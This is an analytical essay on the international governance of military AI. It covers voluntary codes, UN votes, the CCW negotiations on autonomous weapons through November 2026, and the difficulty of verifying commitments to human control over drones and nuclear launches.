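Suppose an army wants to buy a drone whose software recognises tanks. Without a code, the manufacturer might demonstrate the drone on a summer afternoon at a firing range, where it finds 95 of 100 tanks. The army might then buy it and let commanders use it anywhere.

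An endorsing state would first write down the intended use, for example attacks on tanks in open country by day. Its testers would try to make the software fail, using decoys, smoke, and tractors and buses that look roughly like tanks from above. The contract would make payment depend on passing these tests. A commander who wanted to use the drone in a town at night would have to wait for new tests. If the software kept learning in the field, the army would monitor it to check that its safety features still worked. The army would also record the drone's mistakes and train operators on the conditions in which it tends to make them.

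All this costs money and delays the weapon, perhaps by months. The codes don't say how much testing is enough. Suppose the testers show the software 30 buses and it never mistakes one for a tank. Software that gets 1 bus in 10 wrong would still pass this test about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04), so the army can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the army would need around 300 trials without a mistake, and for 0.1%, around 3,000.

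An army that ran 30 trials and one that ran 3,000 could both claim to have followed the code. Steene and Jenks sensibly say that testing should be more rigorous where failure would do more harm, but this leaves each government to choose the number of trials. The buses in the test also have to resemble those the drone will meet, and in a war the enemy will try to disguise its tanks.

How much an endorsing state has to change also depends on its existing practices. The United States already required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's existing principles. The United States therefore had to change very little to follow the declaration it wrote. A country that buys its drones abroad and has no testing office would have to hire people, build a test range and sometimes turn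 down a weapon its soldiers want.

### Whether the codes ask enough

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called the declaration's endorsers "a voluntary grouping of a hodgepodge of nations". He praised the State Department's effort but said it amounted to sharing information and that the countries whose military AI is most worrying were absent. TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, which quoted him, listed China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Brazil among the countries that had not endorsed the declaration. His criticism applies even more to REAIM since the A Coruña summit, because the United States has not endorsed the latest text either.

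Critics can also point to the wording. In *Pathways to Action*, the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to follow the recommendations. The invitation includes the states themselves, but strictly speaking they promise nothing. Some of the recommendations begin with "consider" or "encourage". The Political Declaration uses the firmer phrase "will implement", but it has become inactive.

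Defenders of voluntary codes answer that good practice can spread without a treaty or the great powers. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because each fears accepting limits that its adversaries don't. The dilemma applies only partly to testing, because an army gains from testing its weapons even if its enemy does none. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank wastes a warhead, and one that mistakes a friendly tank for an enemy one is worse. But testing takes time, and an army that tests for six months may face one that fields a cruder weapon in six weeks.

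Shared tests might also spread through the arms trade. If 20 endorsing states wrote the same test into their contracts, a manufacturer in a country outside the code would have to pass it to sell to them, and might not make a second, untested version for other buyers. Many countries outside NATO buy rifles that fire NATO's standard cartridges, though no treaty requires it. But anyone can check whether a cartridge fits a rifle, whereas a buyer often can't tell how honestly a manufacturer ran its tests.

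So far there is little evidence of this outcome. The declaration's working group on assurance had only about ten months before the pause, hardly enough time to agree on a common test. The critics are right that the codes do nothing to restrain China, Russia or, at present, the United States. The reply to them is plausible for testing, since self-interest gives an army much of its reason to test. It is much weaker for measures that mainly help the other side, such as opening a facility to foreign visitors.

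*Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that smaller powers shouldn't worry much about whether Washington and Beijing take part. It suggests that REAIM could take over some of the training and advice that the declaration used to provide to countries with less expertise. That would suit the countries most likely to buy AI weapons without being able to test them.

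The REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027 will be a chance to try this. Kenya's Ministry of Defence says in *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027, a First* (2026) that the summit will concentrate on putting commitments into practice and building expertise within defence institutions. Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit and held regional consultations in August 2025, in which 17 African countries took part.

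Harjani would prefer that the Nairobi summit not focus on producing a fourth text. He suggests working groups to write guidelines on specific issues, an idea he takes from the declaration. He also suggests a permanent forum for companies and more regional training. A working group on testing could start with how many trials a weapon should pass before an army uses it, which neither code specifies.

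## The United Nations: votes on military AI and the treaty talks on autonomous weapons

The voluntary codes cover only the states that endorse them. Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, whose members discuss military AI in two main settings. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote and no state has a veto, but the resolutions are only recommendations. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, can produce binding law, but its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

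The CCW works through protocols, each covering one kind of weapon or hazard and binding only the states that accept it. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army depended on them, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. The parties tightened the rules on mines in 1996 and agreed in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions, but they have adopted no protocol since. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would like to repeat the success with lasers, but several armies already want these weapons much more than any army wanted blinding lasers.

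### The General Assembly and military AI

The General Assembly has two series of resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on autonomous weapons. It first took up the general topic in 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The resolution it adopted that December called on states to share good practices with developing countries. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, focusing on what a United Nations summary called "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and so left autonomous weapons to the CCW.

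The United States was one of 22 sponsors listed on the UN General Assembly's 2024 draft resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. A year later it voted against the follow-up resolution, which the Assembly adopted by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, according to the United Nations.

The main new step in the 2025 resolution was a three-day discussion. In its explanation of vote, the United States rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called trying to decide AI's future there a "gross violation of national sovereignty". The text imposed no controls, so the Americans were objecting to what might follow from it. There is some reason for that fear, since UN treaties often begin with harmless-looking talks. But the 2024 text that Washington had sponsored also set up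 further discussion, so the change was in American policy rather than in the resolution.

Russia changed much less. It has opposed the military AI resolutions from the start and told the Assembly in October 2025 that the CCW's expert group was "the best forum" for the subject, according to the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China almost certainly voted for the 2025 text, since the UN lists it neither as an opponent nor as an abstainer. In the same session, it abstained on the narrower text about AI in nuclear command, which made demands of nuclear-armed states. Beijing seems more comfortable with UN resolutions that start discussions than with ones that tell its armed forces what to do.

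The three-day discussion took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants worried that faster targeting leaves less time for informed human judgement. They considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. They mainly agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador asked governments to think about next steps before the Assembly's autumn session.

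In the First Committee's October 2026 debate, the United States repeated its earlier objection but used a new term for the subject. It said the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* (in French). Pakistan replied, in effect, that armies were already using AI to identify targets. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control.

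The United States and China, which both have a veto in the Security Council, also disagreed there in a debate on AI in September 2026. The American representative opposed global governance of AI and warned against shifting responsibility to international organisations, while China called for limits and close cooperation on safety, according to the Russian site CNews. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, recast his country's complaint about chip controls as an argument about governance, saying that some major powers were trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

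Russia does use majority votes when they suit it. In autumn 2026 the Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved Russia's own AI resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution promotes sharing AI technology with poorer countries and, according to CNews, explicitly excludes military uses.

### From guiding principles to a draft

The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 a Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years, set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is open to all parties, and diplomats do much of the talking.

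The group's first notable result was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. The principles state that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Others cover legal reviews of new weapons and the risk that terrorists might acquire them. The United States, Russia and China could all accept the list partly because it neither defines autonomous weapons nor bans them.

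Progress then slowed. The 2021 Review Conference continued the meetings without setting a specific goal, and UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, concluded that a process outside the CCW now looked like the only way forward. In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). "Instrument" is deliberately vague and can mean a treaty or a political declaration. The phrase let supporters of a treaty work on its contents while opponents denied that they were negotiating one.

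The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. At the second session of 2024 the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned the states' proposals into a "rolling text", which he revised as they argued over it. The text would prohibit some systems and set rules for the rest on matters such as testing, training and human control. Earlier versions would have banned weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise comply with the law of war. Existing law already forbids such weapons, so a treaty with only these bans would mainly confirm that this law applies to autonomous weapons.

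The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, as well as those designed or used to target people directly. The second ban would outlaw a drone that hunts for soldiers, even if it never misidentified a civilian as one. Armies have much more reason to resist this ban because it is a new restriction.

At the group's March 2026 session, the number of states in favour of using the rolling text as the basis for negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 within a week, partly because a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

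### The disputed words

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The states argued over almost every part of this definition, partly because the rules would not cover any weapon outside it.

In den Bosch explained the final definition on 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not what its makers designed it to do. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. Under those, a manufacturer could have kept a drone with an autonomous mode outside the definition by selling it as a remotely piloted weapon.

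He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If the people planning an attack have identified a particular enemy formation, sending a weapon against it does not count as letting the machine choose. It does count if they tell the weapon to attack a class of objects, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which ones to hit. The distinction helps classify the Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. If its operators had chosen the station's propane tanks, the system could fall outside the definition. If they only sent it to the area with instructions to find something that looked like fuel storage, it would fall inside. But an investigator examining the wreckage would see the same drone in both cases.

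Negotiators had more trouble with "control". For most of the talks, the draft required "context-appropriate human judgment and control". *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the meetings, reports long debates over what this meant. "Context-appropriate" is sensible, because a ship shooting down missiles needs a different kind of supervision from a drone over a town, but it also gives each army a lot of room to decide what is appropriate. At consultations in January 2026, participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

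The version adopted in September requires "control and human judgment", which Italy said people could exercise "directly or indirectly". RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text during the final session and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. This requirement was probably the most practical rule in the draft. Two and a half months later Bessent announced that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The two American positions are compatible only if a person can be "involved" without checking the target.

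Türkiye accepted the report but stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has, and that control doesn't mean constant direct control. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. A consensus on these terms is weaker than it sounds, because a state can accept every paragraph while denying that any of them changes its obligations.

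The group still adopted the report by consensus, and in den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Most of the other delegates were more restrained when they discussed it the following week, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. France listed subjects still missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. That gap is serious for weapons whose behaviour can change with a software update. The United States also said that the review of modifications was unfinished, though it concluded that the group needed more time.

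### China's definition, and a drone that can be called back

China has said for years that it supports a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In working papers submitted to the expert group in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control for its entire mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
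- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities in ways people did not expect.

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five. Suppose a crew launches a loitering drone with an explosive warhead. It circles for two hours over an area 20 kilometres across, looks for armoured vehicles and dives at the first one it recognises. Nobody approves the target, but the crew can call the drone back by radio. The table compares this drone with an otherwise identical one that has no radio, like the Russian V2Us that Ukrainian analysts examined.

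| China's feature | Drone with a recall link | Same drone without a radio |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human control for the entire mission | No | Arguably yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No, it seeks vehicles | No |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No |

Neither drone is unacceptable by this standard. The drone with a recall link has one of the five features, and even the one that nobody can stop has only three. Probably no army would want a weapon with all five, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. China also has practical reasons not to define the category more broadly, because it has owned drones that loiter and home in on radars since it bought the Harpy from Israel in the 1990s.

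The expert group's definition would cover both drones, because each can select and attack a target by itself. It would bring them under the rules on human control and testing, but would not ban either. The recall button would count as one way of exercising control, and governments could argue about whether it was good enough.

It might not be. If the dive takes 15 seconds and one operator is watching three drones attack at once, the operator has 5 seconds per drone to notice a mistake and cancel the attack. The radio is also most likely to fail near the enemy, who will be jamming it, so the designer has to decide what the drone does when it loses contact. If it flies home, a cheap jammer can defeat it, but if it carries on, the crew can recall it only where it is least likely to meet an enemy.

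China's 2022 paper is more useful where it describes *acceptable* autonomous weapons, which always remain under human control and which people can suspend at any time. The drone without a radio fails that test too, so under the Chinese scheme it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. If diplomats could turn the description of acceptable weapons into a rule, it would restrict real weapons, including some that Russia appears to be using. They would do better to press Beijing on that passage than on its list of five features.

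### Six days in November

Before the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch treaty negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They wanted to finish within a year, a timetable campaigners supported. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus and called a negotiation with a deadline "the only credible way" forward.

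The United States wanted a much longer process than the seven states did, and a different goal. In September it had asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and subgroups on technical and legal issues. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a weak source that rewrites other outlets' stories, says Washington proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report by The Guardian, says the proposal was for five years to agree on a mandate.

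The conference debated none of this on the first day. It could not adopt an agenda because Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. Russia complained in particular of the EU's "irresponsible behaviour", according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Rússia atrapalha negociação na ONU para regular armas autônomas*. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat presiding, stopped the meeting before noon and began private consultations. Six hours later he was still looking for a solution, and the Russian delegate assured him of Russia's "full, positive and constructive support", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

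Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid public criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine, which may be part of the explanation. The delay also helped Russia in the negotiations. The conference had five days and needed everyone's agreement by the end, so each lost day made it more likely that the other states would settle for whatever Russia could accept. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately dragged out the discussions and had not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a compromise. Several formal meetings were cancelled because of the dispute, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

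The delay also kept the conference from its other main job, checking how well the parties are carrying out the existing protocols, including those on mines and incendiary weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called that "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). On the last day, Egypt protested loudly against the exclusion of several states that are not parties to the convention.

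American delegates also said that at the Shenzhen summit Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to RBC-Ukraine, but they still declined to support a binding treaty. Their account of the conversation is more cautious than Bessent's because they described a discussion rather than an agreement.

The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years and to recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol, according to Anews. The mandate is an advance on the one from 2023, which required the group to produce only elements of an instrument. But it doesn't mention negotiating a treaty, and the group must now take up whether the instrument should be binding, which has divided the parties for a decade. Any of the 128 parties can still block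 a decision on that in 2028.

Thöni and Nakamitsu both called the outcome a "significant achievement", though Nakamitsu admitted that it could be judged by what it achieved or by what it lacked. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, complained that states would be talking "for the 14th year". The states with a veto could all accept the text mainly because none of them gave up anything that mattered.

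### Where China stands

Reports on China's position seem to conflict. According to RBC-Ukraine, The Guardian reported that China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one. Yet in October China had abstained when 163 states voted for a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate spoke for less than a minute, supporting the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and a "mutually acceptable mandate".

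Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". But the positions are consistent. China can support a protocol in principle if it is negotiated in the CCW, where China can block wording it dislikes, and if the banned category is close to the one in China's working papers. A majority vote in New York gives it neither safeguard. Abstaining there also sets China apart from the United States and Russia, which voted no, and this helps its relations with developing countries that want a treaty.

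China is therefore neither the leader of the opposition nor a reliable supporter. It has not had to choose so far, because Russian and American objections stop the process before anyone can ask China to accept a definition. If Russia and the United States dropped their objections, China's five features would probably become the main obstacle.

### What 163 votes are worth

The vote in October was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. A year earlier the committee had approved a milder text by 156 to 5, asking the Geneva group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

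That is 92% of the votes cast, but it overstates the support for a binding treaty. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement in Geneva. Since only 14 states voted against the resolution or abstained, several of these six very probably voted for it. The resolution's call for negotiations leaves their outcome open, and voting for it does not commit a state to anything. RBC-Ukraine reports that over 100 states insisted on new law in Geneva, but even that count is slightly uncertain. France, for instance, said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and was later reported to favour mixing binding and non-binding rules.

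Secretary-General António Guterres had set a harder goal. CNA describes it as starting negotiations by 2026, but Nakamitsu said Guterres wanted a binding treaty "negotiated and even concluded" by the end of the year. In den Bosch had already said in March that the deadline would "realistically be missed", in ThePrint's words. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 without a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one. Governments could now agree on a text in 2028 at the earliest, and would then need time to ratify it.

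### Whether to leave Geneva

States that want a treaty could negotiate one in a forum where no state has a veto, as they have done before. In 1996, after the CCW had produced disappointing rules on landmines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and they finished the treaty in about 14 months. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3.

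The main argument for doing this again is that armies are already building autonomous weapons into their forces, and a weapon is easier to prohibit before generals have planned around it. Requiring consensus also lets a single government limit what all the others can agree to. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, which matches the time the landmine treaty took.

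A treaty can also affect countries that refuse to join. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban, but the legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly stopped, and for long periods the United States restricted its own use of them. Some major powers may join later, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, seven years after the vote.

But the countries whose weapons cause most concern would probably stay outside such a treaty. None of the seven states that proposed negotiations is a leading producer of autonomous weapons, so a treaty among them and their supporters would mostly restrict countries that have little to give up. It would also be difficult for some supporters, such as Ukraine, which reportedly favours a protocol or is open to one but could hardly accept limits on its drones in a treaty that did not bind Russia.

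The landmine ban is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Many officers in the 1990s thought anti-personnel mines were of limited use, whereas software that guides a drone through the last stretch of its flight makes it several times more likely to hit its target. Mines are also easy to recognize, while a banned drone may differ from a permitted one only in its code, which makes it harder to shame the owner. And several European countries have recently left the mine ban because they fear Russia, which suggests that the countries most likely to fight are also the most likely to abandon such treaties.

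Some governments outside the great powers also dislike the idea of moving the talks out of Geneva. South Africa, which wants binding negotiations, warned in September that the move would deepen divisions, and South Korea and India warned against fragmentation. India's concern is partly self-interested, since in Geneva it can block a rule it dislikes. South Africa's is harder to dismiss because it wants the same result as the campaigners.

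A possible halfway course is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a special conference on a new protocol. Panama suggested in September that states explore this. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, one more than the 65 needed for a majority of the 128 parties. They could therefore call a special conference without Russian or American consent, but the conference would probably still adopt the protocol by consensus, so Russia could block the text.

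The case for leaving Geneva immediately doesn't seem strong. The expert group has a text and two years to improve it, and any treaty written elsewhere would start from the same text. The case for leaving in 2028 if the group fails is much better, and supporters of a treaty would help their cause by saying now that they would leave then. The threat might not sway Russia or the United States, which could tolerate a treaty they never joined. But it could sway India, South Korea and Japan, which all want the major powers to take part in writing the rules. Russia would find it harder to hold up a conference if those three were also pressing for it to finish.

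## Whether the commitments can be checked, and whether militaries have changed course

No pledge, code or resolution on military AI obliges a government to let in inspectors. Governments dislike inspectors in any field, and software is harder to inspect than the missiles that earlier agreements limited. A rival therefore has to take most promises of human control on trust, or judge them by what the other side's armed forces buy, teach and use.

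### Two identical drones

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the newer SS-25, which looked the same from the outside but carried one warhead instead of three. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Nobody could change the reading without changing what was inside the missile.

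An army might have 1,000 copies of one drone, each with a camera, a radio, a warhead and a small computer that recognises vehicles. When the software finds a tank, it checks a single setting. If the setting is "ask", the drone sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval. If it is "attack", the drone dives at the tank. Drones with different settings have the same parts, weight and code, so an inspector can tell them apart only by reading the setting.

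Suppose inspectors do this on Monday and find all 1,000 drones set to "ask". If changing one by cable takes 30 seconds, ten technicians can switch the whole fleet on Tuesday in 50 minutes. They can switch it back just as fast before the next visit, which would come about 20 days later at the rate New START allowed.

Finding the "attack" setting wouldn't prove much either. An honest army has a reason to keep it, because a drone that waits for approval is useless once the enemy jams its radio. If a treaty banned the setting, inspectors would have to show that nothing else in the code did the same job, and the army could load different code the next day. Even permanently locking a drone to "ask" wouldn't guarantee that a person approves its attacks. The drone can check that an approval came with the right password, but a short program at the base could send that password in response to every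 request.

Some researchers hope that states could use chips to prove compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may want to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop "in some sense". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign a certificate of what they have run, such as which model produced which output from which input. Developers have already released a limited version. But the proposal is meant for large-scale AI development, and the paper warns that making chips tamper-proof poses major technical challenges. Drones are probably harder to verify than data centres, because a drone's owner can take it apart in private and add a second computer that the certificate doesn't cover.

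*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers visits to data centres and chip stores feasible now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a study that judged the strictest level of auditing, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspections might help to check where an army trains its largest models, but they would probably miss software for recognising tanks, which runs on a pocket-sized computer.

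A ban on the computer would be easier to check than a rule about the setting, because a drone without hardware capable of recognising targets can't select them. But armies would also lose the software that guides a drone through its last seconds of flight, and they are unlikely to give up that accuracy for easier inspections.

Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI to biological weapons, where the same research serves medicine and war, private companies do much of it, and laboratories all over the world have the skills. Decades of negotiation have produced no inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. They expect military AI to be even harder to inspect because software is intangible and changes quickly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that states probably won't accept checks on AI as burdensome as those on nuclear weapons while they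 consider AI security a lower priority. Their view may have changed somewhat since the incidents of summer 2026, but no government has offered to open its military software to a rival.

### What an inspector could see of a nuclear launch

An inspector would have more to look at in a nuclear launch procedure than in a drone. For example, American land-based missile crews work in pairs, and an inspector could watch a drill, read the checklist and see that both officers have to act. This would be decent evidence that people carry out a launch order.

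The visitor would learn much less about the earlier steps. Warning software runs at other sites, and someone looking at a screen can't tell whether an analyst or a program wrote the words "attack confirmed". The Lima pledge concerns the leader's decision, which a foreign inspector is unlikely to see.

Proving that there is no second way to launch would be even harder. A visitor to an ordinary Russian missile base would see officers following orders, but would not learn whether Perimeter could send those orders after the country's leaders were dead. To rule out a hidden automatic system, inspectors would have to trace every communication line to the missiles. No nuclear power would hand over a map of those lines, because it would show an enemy what to destroy in a first strike.

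CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), an early catalogue of possible safeguards from a Washington think tank, argues that the difficulty of verifying a pledge of human control matters less than it seems. Most states would sign such a pledge only if it matched what they already did, so a state that cheated would gain little at the others' expense. A state that wants human control for its own safety can also adopt it without checking whether others have done the same.

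This is persuasive for a state that feels secure. A state that expects a first strike to kill its leaders has more reason to cheat. A secret automatic system wouldn't deter anybody, but it might calm the state's own leaders. CNAS concedes that some governments could wait out a doubtful warning more easily if they knew that retaliation was assured, and that banning automatic systems might push them to fire early. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that countries confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear forces. If so, a rival could get some idea of how much reason a country has to take those risks by counting its submarines, but not by visiting a launch centre.

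CNAS also suggests that states agree to keep people aboard any nuclear delivery vehicle designed to return, such as a bomber. This rule would be fairly easy to check, because a cockpit is visible and removing it means redesigning the aircraft. States would give up little by accepting it, since as far as CNAS knew in 2021, none deployed an uncrewed nuclear bomber or submarine. The rule would not cover Russia's Poseidon torpedo, which is not designed to return.

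### Ways to build confidence without full verification

Since complete verification is not feasible, most proposals are meant to provide partial reassurance. They differ in how much they would reveal and how useful that information would be to an enemy.

*Exchanging doctrine* means giving the other side the military documents that set out who may authorise what. The other side can then compare what an army teaches with how that army behaves in exercises. But if an enemy learns from a manual that ships switch to automatic fire when more than ten missiles approach, it might send nine, or use cheap decoys to trigger the automatic mode. Two governments could leave out such numbers and still exchange the general rules, but they could also write a reassuring manual for foreigners and train from another one. Lawfare describes regular doctrine exchanges as a traditional way of telling harmless behaviour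 from hostile behaviour, but warns that lying is easier when the technology offers little evidence of how a state plans to use it.

*Shared test standards* would commit both sides to a common method of testing, including the conditions in which software must recognise a target. They could publish the method but keep the results secret, because an army that learned its rival's drones fail in snow could choose to attack in snow. CNAS compares this with legal reviews of new weapons, a practice the United States promotes without releasing its own reviews.

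Even the method carries a risk, since a rival that tests better will field better weapons. CNAS leaves open whether a reliable enemy drone is more dangerous than an unreliable one. That probably depends on whether the two sides are already at war. In peacetime, an unreliable drone near a disputed island is more dangerous because it could start a war by mistake. Once a war has begun, most generals would prefer the enemy's drones to be unreliable.

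Tamper-evident logs would record each human approval, with the time, the operator and what the operator saw. Each entry would include a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain from there on. But the army could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of civilian software agents, therefore doesn't count a chain as tamper-evident if only the system that wrote it has signed it. An outsider needs to check the chain against something the system did not write, such as a second record or an anchor held elsewhere.

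An army could provide the anchor by sending its rival the day's final fingerprint every midnight, a string of perhaps 64 characters that reveals nothing about the strikes. If the two sides later disagreed about one strike out of 200, the army could disclose the log entry for that strike. If the log used a branching structure instead of a simple chain, the army would need only eight more fingerprints to prove that the entry was in the original log, and the other 199 entries would stay secret.

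The anchor stops an army from changing a record later, but not from recording something false at the time or omitting a strike. It also can't show that the operator thought about the picture. The approval times would give a hint, since an operator who approved every strike in a second and a half probably wasn't checking much. An army would be reluctant to hand over such evidence after a disaster, when its rival would most want it.

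People with inside knowledge could fill some of these gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes, partly because they can test promises too loosely defined for technical checks. An operator, for example, would know whether anyone had ever rejected a target. But the paper is about AI projects in general, and a soldier who told a foreign inspector how drone strikes work could go to prison.

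*Observed exercises* let foreign officers watch people and machines working together. European states have invited observers to large exercises since the 1980s. In an exercise involving AI, the hosts could let the visitors insert a false target, such as a school bus labelled as a missile launcher, and see whether the operators caught it. The visitors would also learn how fast the drones fly, how many one person can manage and perhaps which radio frequencies they use. The hosts would send their best operators, but even a staged exercise would have some value because the unit would have to practise refusing a target.

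*Limits on where autonomous systems operate* are the easiest to check, since each side can watch the area for itself. CNAS suggests keeping such systems out of demilitarised zones, airliner routes or disputed territory. The two-drone problem arises again if the limit covers only autonomous systems, because a boat steered by software looks much like one steered by radio. The rule would therefore have to cover all uncrewed craft, which would make it simpler to enforce, but governments would find it harder to accept. They might also fear that staying out of disputed waters would weaken their claim to them.

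They could instead agree on how uncrewed craft behave. CNAS proposes an agreement modelled on the 1972 one on incidents at sea, because other countries can observe a drone's behaviour without seeing its code. Uncrewed boats might, for example, have to keep 500 metres from crewed warships and hold fire unless fired upon. Such an agreement would put few secrets at risk. Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, publicly argued for US–China safeguards on military AI in February 2020, citing the same 1972 agreement. But the two countries have had weaker agreements on encounters at sea and in the air since 1998, and dangerous encounters have continued.

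### The United States

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. An organisation that wants to develop one must pass a rigorous review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

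The talks with China can't have caused the policy, which is eleven years older than the Woodside summit. The 2023 revision came almost ten months before the summit. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official Pentagon account, attributes the revision to new technology and to changes in the department and the security environment, and says that the core of the policy stayed the same. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the 2012 directive was valid for at most ten years, which may also have prompted the revision.

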